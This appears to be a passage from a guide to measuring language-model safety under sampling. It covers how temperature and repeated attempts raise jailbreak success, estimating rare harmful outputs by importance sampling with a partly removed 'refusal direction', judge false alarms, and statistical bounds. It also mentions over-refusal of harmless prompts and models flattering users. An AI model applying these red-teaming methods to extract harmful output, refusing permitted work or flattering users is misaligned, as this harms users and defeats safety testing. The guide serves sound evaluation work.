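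All six models moved away from 50%, whereas the two-option formula predicts a slight move towards it. The shifts are small enough that this could be chance, but it could also happen because a model has several ways of wording its usual response. Suppose that at temperature 1 a response opens with "Sure" 40% of the time, "Sorry" 30% and "Unfortunately" 30%. Greedy decoding always picks "Sure" and complies. Sampling at temperature 0.7 opens with one of the two refusals 57% of the time, because their probabilities add up. A mostly cautious model may have many prompts like this, while a permissive model may have many where greedy decoding refuses but sampling usually complies.

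Other comparisons in this range have mixed results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares temperatures 0 and 0.7 on fine-tuned models, averaging over five training runs per configuration. It reports no discernible effect on harmfulness for the Mistral-based models. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) tests jailbreaks at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1 and reports that the attack success rate rose with temperature for most models. Sampling made some models much less safe but barely affected others.

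For *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with top-p and top-k off. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1, where 3.0% of responses complied fully. Larsen suggests that the text may have become less coherent and failed to engage with the request, so the low figure need not mean that the models had become safer. Some responses could also have moved from full to partial compliance, which was labelled separately.

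Chouldechova and colleagues estimated how likely each of 100 harmful prompts was to succeed under different decoding settings. The average probability of success with a single response was mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the probabilities for individual prompts spread out greatly as the temperature rose. This is close to the pattern in the two-prompt example, and it explains why a test that keeps the most harmful of many responses can detect a temperature effect that a test with one response per prompt misses.

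*Code Red!* (2025) describes a more adversarial test, using requests for harmful software. An optimisation program adjusted temperature, top-p, top-k and a penalty on repeated words in ten models to maximise the share of harmful responses. The share rose marginally or not at all, and temperature accounted for more of the change than any other setting. The program had only ten tries per model to search all four settings, so it could have missed a more harmful combination. It also optimised the overall share, whereas an attacker who needs help with one request can pick the settings that work best for it.

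### Reasoning models up to temperature 1.2

Models that reason before they answer generate many more tokens in which sampling could change the outcome. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the decoding settings of two small DeepSeek reasoning models, R1-7B and R1-8B. They measured Safe@1, the average share of responses that are safe, and Safe@K, the share of requests for which all $K$ responses are safe ($K$ is normally 5). If the judge labels a response unsafe exactly when the attack succeeds, Safe@K is 100% minus the attack success rate with $K$ attempts.

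Safety fell as the temperature rose. For R1-7B, Safe@K dropped from 30% to less than 20% by temperature 1.2. A request fails if any of its five responses is unsafe, so a fairly small change in the average rate of safe responses could produce that drop. If every request had the same chance of a safe response, lowering that chance from 79% to 72% would lower Safe@5 from 30% to 20%.

Changing top-p or top-k had little effect in the same experiments. DeepSeek's default temperature for these models is 0.6, where top-p often has little left to remove. In the two-option example, compliance at 0.6 is only 0.7% before top-p is applied. If Jiang and colleagues kept the default temperature while varying top-p, their result is weak evidence of what top-p would do at temperature 1 or above.

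*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the same two models even after extra safety training. More attacks succeeded as temperature, top-p or top-k increased, and temperature had the largest effect. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, the success rate rose sharply for both models above temperature 0.8. Because both papers used the same underlying models, their agreement is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

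The main results in *SafeChain* can't be used to compare greedy decoding with sampling. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, Safe@1 for R1-14B was 42.8% with greedy decoding and 58.0% with sampling. The greedy run used all 310 requests and the sampled run used only 60 of them, so the 15-point gap could come from the choice of requests.

Whether a model reasons made far more difference than its temperature. Jiang and colleagues forced R1-7B to start its answer after an empty reasoning section. With greedy decoding on the full StrongReject set, Safe@1 rose from 36.4% to 99.7%. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, since the judge read the reasoning as well as the answer. Across the R1 models, 22.4% of StrongReject responses combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer, and removing the reasoning eliminates that source of failures. Removing it also makes the model less capable.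 *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* reports that R1-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was 50.0% with reasoning and 19.3% without. An evaluator who compares temperatures on a reasoning model should keep the reasoning setting fixed, because changing it could obscure the effect of temperature.

### Refusals at temperatures from 1 to 2

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su et al., 2026) tested higher temperatures, which users choose for creative writing and other tasks that need varied text. The study used seven open-weight models with reasoning switched off, and gave them 1,300 harmful and 1,350 harmless prompts. Each model responded to every prompt first with greedy decoding, then ten times at each of three temperatures. A majority vote of three judge models determined which responses were refusals.

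Their main measure is greedy-refusal preservation. This is the share of sampled responses that are still coherent refusals, counting only prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding. It averaged 96.8% at temperature 1, 95.1% at 1.5 and 91.9% at 2 across the seven models and three prompt sets. The table averages each model's three prompt sets with equal weight, except in the last column, which pools all the prompts the model refused.

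| Model | Limits on sampling | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | Refused prompts with a coherent non-refusal in ten samples, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 95.1% | 92.8% | 91.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 96.4% | 94.7% | 93.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Top-p 0.95, top-k 20 | 95.9% | 94.4% | 86.7% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 97.6% | 96.3% | 94.6% | 20.3% |
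| Gemma 4 E4B | Top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 95.2% | 92.0% | 88.3% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 98.4% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | P-less sampling | 99.1% | 97.9% | 92.2% | 15.6% |

P-less sampling is another method of removing unlikely tokens, which adapts to the shape of the probabilities instead of using a fixed top-p.

The lost refusals were concentrated in a minority of prompts. At temperature 2, roughly 8% of Qwen2.5's samples on refused prompts were coherent non-refusals. If that chance were the same for every refused prompt, more than half of the prompts would have produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples, but only 25% did. For most prompts, refusal is so probable that even temperature 2 rarely changes the outcome.

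Preservation starts at 100% and can only fall, because it leaves out the prompts that the model answered under greedy decoding, some of which become refusals under sampling. The ordinary refusal rate on harmful prompts, which counts changes in both directions, fell by only about 3 percentage points on average between greedy decoding and temperature 2.

For Qwen2.5, many of the changes cancelled out. With greedy decoding, the model refused 1,019 of the 1,300 harmful prompts. In an average run at temperature 2, it no longer gave a coherent refusal to about 75 of these, but it refused about 40 of the 281 that it had answered before. The outcome therefore changed for about 115 prompts, but the refusal rate fell only from 78.4% to 75.7%, a net difference of about 35 prompts.

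Some of the refused prompts were harmless, so losing a refusal can correct an over-refusal. Gemma 4 E4B answered 71.0% of the harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, one of the three sets, with greedy decoding and 76.6% at temperature 2. But sampling lowered the share of *XSTest*'s harmless questions that Qwen3.8 answered from 94.4% to 82.8%. These figures count incoherent responses as failures, but such responses made up at most 7.2% of any model's responses to any set, so at least 4 points of Qwen3.8's drop must be new refusals.

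Howard and colleagues also propose a way to stop temperature from weakening refusals. Their method begins a greedy response and checks whether its opening words match known refusals. If they do, it returns the greedy response. Otherwise, it discards the opening and samples normally. This raised average preservation at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%, while adding 2 to 4% to the typical time per request for prompts that the model answers. The method also preserves mistaken refusals, so the share of harmless prompts answered was up to 8.1 points lower than under plain sampling. A product using this method would refuse much as it does under greedy decoding, even if its configuration listed a temperature of 2, so an evaluator would have to test it with the method in place.

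### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from studies testing different temperature ranges. Xie and colleagues tested temperatures no higher than 0.7, while Howard and colleagues started at 1. The two-option example predicts hardly any change in the lower range and a large one in the upper range. Most of the tests that stopped at 1 or below found small or inconsistent effects, but those results don't rule out larger effects at 1.5 or 2.

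Results also differ between models under the same settings. At temperature 2, Gemma 4 E4B lost 11.7% of the refusals it gave under greedy decoding, while Gemma 4 12B lost only 3.5% with the same top-p and top-k. A result for one model may therefore not hold for larger or smaller models in the same family. Size is also a poor predictor of the loss, since Qwen3.8, the largest model in the study, lost the most.

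The same responses can look stable or alarming depending on the measure. In the two-prompt example, temperature 2 leaves the average unchanged but nearly doubles the attack success rate, and greedy-refusal preservation falls to 82%. Preservation is useful to a developer who wants sampled responses to match the greedy decision, but it doesn't measure whether the model refuses less overall.

Temperature changes how a model words its refusals, which can affect how a judge scores them. Howard and colleagues examined the harmful prompts that Qwen2.5 had refused under greedy decoding. A list of standard refusal openings matched 72.5% of the samples at temperature 1 and 47.3% at temperature 2, while the three-judge vote classified 95.6% and 92.5% as refusals. A keyword judge using that list would have reported a drop of 25 points, compared with about 3 by the vote. Many of the responses the list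 missed were refusals with different openings, such as a remark that the model was there to give legal advice.

High temperatures can also make responses incoherent. When Howard and colleagues first tried Llama 3.1 with its default top-p of 0.9, their detector flagged 70.5% of responses as degenerate (repetitive or nonsensical) at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2. They switched the model to p-less sampling because they could no longer tell from its responses whether it was refusing. Its safety score would have been nearly perfect under a judge that labels gibberish as non-compliance, and close to zero under one that looks only for refusal phrases.

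This may also explain some of the apparent safety that Larsen found at temperature 1, but confirming it would require a count of incoherent responses. Howard and colleagues found almost no incoherent responses for Qwen2.5 at that temperature, but their top-p of 0.8 and top-k of 20 removed unlikely tokens that Larsen's settings left in. Two tests at temperature 1 can differ this much if only one restricts sampling.

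### Picking values and testing around them

A test of ordinary use should copy the product's sampling settings, including any left at their defaults. Developers of open-weight models usually publish recommended settings, and these values differ between models. Jiang and colleagues list temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95 for DeepSeek's smaller R1 models, and temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.8 and top-k 20 for Qwen's QwQ. If both models ran at temperature 0.7 but each kept its own top-p, their sampling conditions would still differ.

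An evaluator comparing several models can run each at its recommended settings, which roughly match how people use them, or run them all at temperature 1 with top-p 1.0 and top-k off to compare their unmodified probabilities. Either approach is defensible, but a ranking that mixes the two is hard to interpret.

For a product that samples, greedy decoding can still serve as a low-compute check between full evaluations. But even when greedy and sampled averages match, greedy decoding can't show which refused prompts the model would answer on a second or third attempt.

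The highest available temperature isn't always the best choice for a worst-case test, because an attacker gains nothing from incoherent responses. It makes more sense to raise the temperature until such responses start to become common, then test a few values below that point, with several attempts at each. The most harmful setting may also differ between requests, so the evaluator should record successes by request and count a request as fulfilled if any permitted setting worked.

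A small grid of temperature and top-p values covers most of these needs. The number of responses per prompt given below is enough for a rough estimate of the averages, but measuring rare failures requires far more.

| Temperature | Top-p | Responses per prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product's | The product's | 5 | Estimate the rate in ordinary use |
| 0 | No effect | 1 | See whether greedy decoding gives a similar rate |
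| 1 | 1.0, with top-k off | 5 | Test the model's unmodified probabilities |
| The highest that users can set and that still gives coherent text | The loosest that users can set | 5 | Look for weaker refusals under loose sampling |

With 440 prompts, the grid requires 7,040 responses. If the product runs at temperature 1 and top-p 1.0, the first and third rows are the same, and a row at temperature 0.7 is a good replacement for the duplicate because many published results use it. If the product uses other values and the first and third rows give different results, another run at the product's temperature with top-p 1.0 and top-k off would show how much of the difference comes from temperature and how much from the limits on sampling. If a model's provider fixes the sampling settings, only the first row is possible.

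All rows need the same prompts, system prompt, output limit and judge. The evaluator should compare them prompt by prompt as well as on average. Suppose that between the greedy run and the product's settings, 30 of the 440 prompts change from refusal to compliance by majority label and 26 change the other way. The harmful compliance rate rises by less than 1 percentage point, even though 56 prompts (13%) have changed. Some of these would probably change between two runs at identical settings, so the evaluator needs to repeat one row before attributing all 56 changes to temperature.

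If the averages agree and few prompts change outcome, the report can give only the rate at the product's settings and note the range tested. If the averages agree but many prompts change outcome, that rate is still a fair estimate for ordinary use, but the report should add an attack success rate for users who can retry. If the averages differ, the report should give the rate and the share of incoherent responses for every row of the grid.

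## Sampling enough responses to see rare failures

An evaluator who samples five responses per prompt will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a hundred responses. Finding such failures, or showing that they are rarer than some limit, requires sampling the same prompt many times.

Repeating a greedy test doesn't help reveal rare failures. If a model fulfils a request for help with fraud 1% of the time when sampled, greedy decoding will normally produce a refusal on every run. It would probably do the same if the model complied 0.001% of the time, or 30%. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that deterministic tests therefore underestimate the risk of rare harmful responses.

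### The chance of at least one failure

If a prompt has a harm probability of $p$, the chance that $k$ independent responses are all harmless is $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one harmful response is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Averaged over the prompts in a test, this is the attack success rate.

Responses are independent if each one comes from a new conversation with the same settings and fresh random draws. A fixed seed can break this condition, because the software may return the same text every time. An attacker who rewords the request after each refusal breaks it too, since $p$ then changes between attempts.

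Suppose a test has 100 harmful prompts. The model responds harmfully 2% of the time to 20 of them and never to the other 80. Greedy decoding gives a refusal for every prompt, so it shows no failures.

| Responses per prompt | Chance of a failure on each of the 20 prompts | Prompts expected to show a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 3.7 |
| 50 | 63.6% | 12.7 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 17.3 |
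| 300 | 99.8% | 20.0 |

The expected share of harmful responses is 0.4% in every row. With one sampled response per prompt, the test has a 67% chance of showing no failures, so switching from greedy decoding to a single random sample barely helps. With 100 responses per prompt, the test exposes about 17 of the 20 vulnerable prompts.

Putting the 0.4% average into the formula with $k = 100$ would give an attack success rate of 33%, almost twice the true 17%, because using the average treats all 100 prompts as slightly vulnerable.

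### Ten thousand responses to each request

Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks, to five open-weight models trained to refuse such requests. For each request, each model produced one greedy response and 10,000 responses sampled at temperature 1. A small language model trained as a judge scored each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and responses scoring 0.75 or higher counted as harmful.

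| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with a harmful response in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Greedy decoding revealed 5 vulnerable requests for Llama 3.1 8B, while repeated sampling revealed about 230. For Olmo 3, the number rose from 1 to 56.

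The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. With few samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but after about 1,000 samples the order reversed. This can happen if one model has a tiny chance of responding harmfully to many requests, while the other has a larger chance on fewer requests. Companies could therefore reasonably prefer different models depending on whether they are worried about a handful of attempts or thousands.

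These percentages count requests, so they don't show how often a harmful response occurs.

### Estimating rare harm with fewer samples

The experiment required more than three million responses per model, which few evaluators could generate. To reduce the number needed, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sampled from an altered, less safe version of the model and then weighted each response to correct for the alteration.

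Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the probability that the altered model does. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 otherwise. The harm probability of the original model is

$$p = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,h(y) = \sum_y Q(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)}\,h(y)$$

The second sum is an average over responses from the altered model. An evaluator can therefore draw $k$ responses $y_1, \ldots, y_k$ from that model and calculate

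$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_j \mid x)}{Q(y_j \mid x)}\,h(y_j)$$

Suppose the original model responds harmfully once in 10,000 times and the altered model does so half the time. If the alteration makes every harmful response 5,000 times as likely, each has a weight of 1/5,000. Among 500 responses from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, so the estimated rate for the original model is $250 \times \frac{1}{5{,}000} \div 500$, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 responses from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful responses.

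The weights vary between responses, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate. The altered model should therefore often produce harmful responses but otherwise stay close to the original. Angell and colleagues averaged the model's internal activations on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts, and used the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". Partly removing this direction from the activations makes the model less likely to refuse.

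To keep the altered model close to the original, they mixed the two models' next-token probabilities. They could also have the altered model write only the opening tokens and the original write the rest. The later tokens then have the same probabilities as under the original model alone, so these cancel out of the weight. They chose the strength of the alteration, the mixture and the switching point through a search on 10% of the requests.

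The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also used it to estimate how often models flatter the user or invent facts, and the reduction in responses was largest for the rarest behaviours. An evaluator could therefore use it to estimate how often a model violates an instruction, even if violations are rare, provided a judge can recognise them.

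The accuracy of the smallest estimates is less certain. If a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful response, 10,000 plain samples will contain about ten, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The main comparison left out requests for which plain sampling found no harm, so it can't show whether estimates far below 1 in 10,000 are right. If the altered model seldom produces some type of harmful response that the original occasionally gives, a few hundred samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

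Importance sampling also requires the model's weights, so developers and people testing open-weight models can use it, but customers with only an API have to rely on plain sampling. Angell and colleagues tested single-turn requests to models without reasoning, although they describe how to extend the method to reasoning models and longer conversations.

Even an accurate estimate applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and the probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude from one wording to another. Phi-4's estimated probability of helping to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for one paraphrase.

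Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to select overestimates, so direct sampling is better evidence. On a subset of 100 requests with 100 responses each, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst paraphrases. The figures were 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5 7B, and 5% and 31% for Phi-4. A typical paraphrase would have less effect than the worst of 25, but these results are a good reason to use some of the samples to test different wordings.

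### False alarms add up too

More responses also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues show how much this can matter in an October 2026 study. They gave Llama 2 7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without rewording them or adding a jailbreak. The temperature was 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running downloaded models. Their main test had used one response per request, and all three automated judges had given the model a success rate of 0%.

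| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 responses |
|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B with StrongREJECT's scoring instructions | 50% |
| Informal manual review | About 42% |

Some responses the keyword judge counted as successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. The manual review relied on one author's subjective judgment, so the 42% figure is rough. It still corresponds to about 21 requests that looked safe when only one response was sampled for each.

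If a judge labels a harmless response harmful with probability $f$, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $k$ responses is $1-(1-f)^k$. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% error rate would make 39.5% of requests look successful after 50 attempts, even if the model never produced anything harmful. After 100 attempts, the share would be 63%. If the manual review was correct, a false-alarm rate of only about 0.15% per response could explain why the model judge's figure was 50% instead of 42%.

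In the invented test with 100 prompts, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise the average failure rate from 0.4% to 1.4%. The number of prompts with at least one apparent failure in 100 responses would rise from about 17 to 70. Missed failures affect this count less, because a vulnerable prompt usually produces more than one harmful response. A judge that had no false alarms but missed a fifth of harmful responses would still find 16 of the 17 prompts.

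The best remedy is to check the responses that the judge flags. In the invented test, it would flag about 140 of the 10,000 responses, and 40 of those would be harmful. A person could read all 140 or run a stricter judge on them first. Testing the judge on a few hundred ordinary responses isn't enough. An error rate of 0.1% would probably not show up in so small a sample, but it would still produce false alarms on about 8 of the 80 safe prompts.

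This problem could be even larger in Angell and colleagues' test, where the judge assessed 10,000 responses per request. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 would falsely flag 63% of requests that never produced harm. The results for Olmo 3 suggest that the real rate was lower. If the judge made mistakes equally often on every model's responses, its error rate couldn't have been much above 2 in 100,000, or it would have flagged more than 17.9% of Olmo's requests. At that rate, false alarms could explain only a small part of the 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. But the judge may make more mistakes on some models' responses than on others, so the comparison between models is less certain than the large increase from repeated sampling.

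### Everyday risk and repeated attempts

At-least-one counts are a poor measure of what ordinary users will experience. In the invented test, a user who sends one of the 100 prompts once has a 0.4% chance of receiving a harmful response, while the attack success rate over 100 attempts is 17%. Any prompt with a harm probability above zero will produce a failure given enough attempts, so an attack success rate can't be interpreted without the number of attempts.

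The average can also make a risk look smaller than it is for a large service. Angell and colleagues note that a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, would produce one a day on average. For some types of harm, such as instructions for a weapon, one success is enough, because the attacker can keep the answer. For others, such as insults, the total number of harmful responses matters more than whether a persistent user can obtain one.

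An evaluator can report both measures from the same responses. Nguyen and colleagues recommend adding a curve that shows how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. Readers can then find the rate for the number of attempts they expect, such as three from a curious customer or a thousand from an attacker with a script.

### What zero failures can rule out

If a test finds no failures, the evaluator can still calculate how large the failure rate might plausibly be. The usual upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For $n$ independent responses, this means solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

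$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero failures in 500 responses are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates a limit of 0.57% for 520 responses and 0.14% for 2,100. Some software uses a two-sided interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 in the calculation and raises the limit for 500 responses to 0.74%, so a report should state which interval it used.

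If all 500 responses come from one prompt, the limit applies only to that prompt. If they come from 500 different prompts, it applies to the average failure rate over prompts of that kind, and the model could still fail every time on a few of them. A model that always fulfilled 1 request in 200 and refused the rest would have an 8% chance of showing no failures across the 500 prompts.

Tests with several responses to each prompt fall between these cases. Ten responses to each of 50 prompts are not equivalent to 500 independent responses, because responses to the same prompt tend to have the same outcome. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

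$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of responses per prompt and $\rho$ measures how strongly their outcomes are correlated. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$, 500 responses carry about as much information as 263 independent ones. A test with no failures can't provide an estimate of $\rho$, so it has to come from an earlier test or a cautious assumption. For a final report, Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation directly, since this formula is only approximate.

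Kaur also describes a case where the unit of counting was unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each prompt at temperature 1. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response is unknown because the card didn't give the number of harmful responses. If each case had at least one harmful response, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

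A sample with no harmful responses cannot show whether harm is possible. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), one prompt produced no harmful samples at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1. The first result was consistent with a harm probability of zero, while the second ruled it out.

Nazeri and colleagues also propose a way to prove that harm is possible without waiting for it to appear in random samples. Their program searches the tree of possible continuations for harmful ones and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. If the judge is right, the true probability of harm is at least this total.

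For one request about explosives, the search proved that Llama 3.2 3B had at least a 4 in 10 million chance of producing a harmful response at temperature 1 with top-k set to 10. Random sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful responses and could only show that the chance was at most 5.2%. These limits are much too far apart to serve as an estimate, but the search did show that the model could produce a response containing one of the judge's listed chemicals.

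### Forecasting beyond the samples

An evaluator may have 100 responses per request but want the attack success rate for 1,000 attempts. Estimating each request's harm probability $p$ as the fraction of its 100 responses that were harmful, then putting it into $1-(1-p)^{1000}$, usually gives a rate that is too low. A request with a true harm probability of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no harmful responses in 100. The estimated success rate would then be zero, although the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is more than 99%.

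Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by assuming that harm probabilities across requests follow a beta distribution. This is a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, with two parameters that control its shape. The evaluator fits the curve to the number of successes for every request, so a request with no observed success still has some chance of succeeding later. If $A_k$ is the attack success rate over $k$ attempts, the forecast for a larger number $K$ is

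$$A_K \approx 1 - (1 - A_k)\left(\frac{k}{K}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ determines how quickly the remaining requests succeed. If 60% have succeeded after 100 attempts, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 75% with $\alpha = 0.2$ and 84% with $\alpha = 0.4$.

Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 harmful requests, with three types of jailbreak, two models and two judges. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 attempts per request were wrong by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 points for the obvious approach. They also found that the ranking of jailbreaks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one jailbreak had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one after 15.

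The beta distribution assumes every request has some chance of succeeding, so the forecast approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. The forecast would eventually be far too high for the invented test, where 80 of the 100 prompts are completely safe. Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100 is reasonable if the fitted curve matches the data, but a forecast for a million attempts would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

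Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the highest harm probability among many new prompts from a much smaller sample. They estimate the harm probability $p$ for each prompt in the sample and extrapolate from the ten highest. The method assumes that $-\ln p$ for the most dangerous prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

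| Number of prompts | $-\ln p$ for the most dangerous prompt | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

In this invented example, the first two rows are measured and the factor is two thirds. None of the 1,000 measured prompts looks dangerous, but the forecast for 100,000 prompts includes one that produces harm about once in 60 attempts.

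Jones and colleagues tested the method with prompts that asked Claude models for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Forecasts for up to 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, the figure was 86%. These forecasts are accurate enough to warn of a problem but too imprecise to publish as rates.

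Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate from the token probabilities without sampling. A smaller test sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku. There, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. The forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the measured ones, but attackers change their prompts when they learn what works.

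Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate the harm probabilities for such forecasts. Using measurements from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases, they reliably predicted the worst case among the other 70%. The random split almost certainly put paraphrases of the same request in both groups, so the result is good evidence about new wordings but weaker evidence about new subjects.

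### Choosing the number of responses

The number of responses per prompt should depend on the rarest failure the test has to find. The table gives the number of independent responses needed for a given chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Failure rate | 50% chance | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

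The 95% column also shows how many failure-free responses are needed to put the upper confidence limit at each failure rate. Ruling out a rate above 1% for one prompt therefore takes 299 responses without a failure. If 440 prompts all had a failure rate of exactly 1%, about 22 would still pass this test by chance.

For a test of ordinary use, adding prompts is usually more useful than sampling hundreds of responses to each one, because prompts differ so much in how likely they are to produce harmful responses. For a test of repeated attacks, the evaluator should sample at least as many responses as an attacker could realistically get. If an account is blocked after 20 refused requests and new accounts are hard to get, 20 responses is a sensible starting point. If anyone can download the model, the evaluator's budget is the only practical limit, and forecasts or importance sampling become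 more useful.

Testing each of 440 prompts 300 times takes 132,000 responses and as many judge labels. A smaller design samples every prompt 20 times, then takes another 300 responses for each of the 50 prompts with the most serious consequences, or 23,800 responses in total. The evaluator should choose these 50 before looking at the results. Following up only the prompts that failed in the first round would skip a prompt with a 0.5% harm probability about 90% of the time. If the evaluator also follows up prompts that failed, only the new responses should go into the estimates of their harm probability, because those prompts were selected for their first-round failures.

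It is also better not to stop at the first failure. Stopping early saves money and still gives the correct attack success rate for the planned number of attempts, but it leaves too little data to estimate the harm probability of each prompt well. If the evaluator keeps all $n$ responses to a prompt and $c$ of them are harmful, the chance that $k$ of them picked at random include a harmful one is

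$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 100 responses are harmful, the formula gives a 2% chance of at least one harmful response in one attempt, 19% in ten and 75% in fifty. Averaging these values over the prompts gives the success rate for every number of attempts up to $k = n$, without further sampling. Feng and colleagues trace the formula to earlier work on code generation, where researchers used it to estimate how often at least one of several attempted programs works.

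For the most serious harms, even the largest practical sample may be too small. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 responses with no failures, and Kaur argues that evaluators should then rely on other evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. A skilled team that searches for failures can provide some of this evidence, but only if it has shown that it can find them in a model known to be unsafe. Each complete search counts as one trial, however many prompts the team sends, because the team bases each prompt on the model's last answer.

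## Fixing the system prompt and chat template

Even with 10,000 responses to a request, an evaluator measures a model's behavior only under the system prompt and chat template used. In Xie and colleagues' tests, adding a system prompt changed one model's harmful compliance rate by 13 percentage points, while switching to greedy decoding changed no model's rate by more than 5. The system prompt and template can also change without the evaluator editing anything.

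### System prompts the evaluator didn't write

A downloaded model's chat template can also supply a system prompt, which is easier to miss than text added by an app or API provider.

The template is usually a short program that comes with the model's tokenizer (the software that converts text into tokens). The template for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, adds message markers. If the first message isn't a system prompt, it also inserts "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." An evaluator who sends only a question and reports "no system prompt" has therefore tested the model with Alibaba's default system prompt.

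The Transformers library from Hugging Face, which many evaluators use to run downloaded models, can print the text that the template produces:

```python
from transformers import AutoTokenizer

tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct")
messages = [{"role": "user", "content": "How do I kill a Python process?"}]
print(tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
    messages, tokenize=False, add_generation_prompt=True))
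```

The output starts with the marker that opens the system turn, followed by Alibaba's two sentences. The question follows in its own turn, and the last line is the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For this model, "no system prompt" could mean several things, depending on what the evaluator sends.

| System prompt in the request | What Qwen2.5 receives |
|---|---|
| None | Alibaba's default prompt |
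| An empty string | A system turn with nothing in it |
| The evaluator's own text | That text, without the default |
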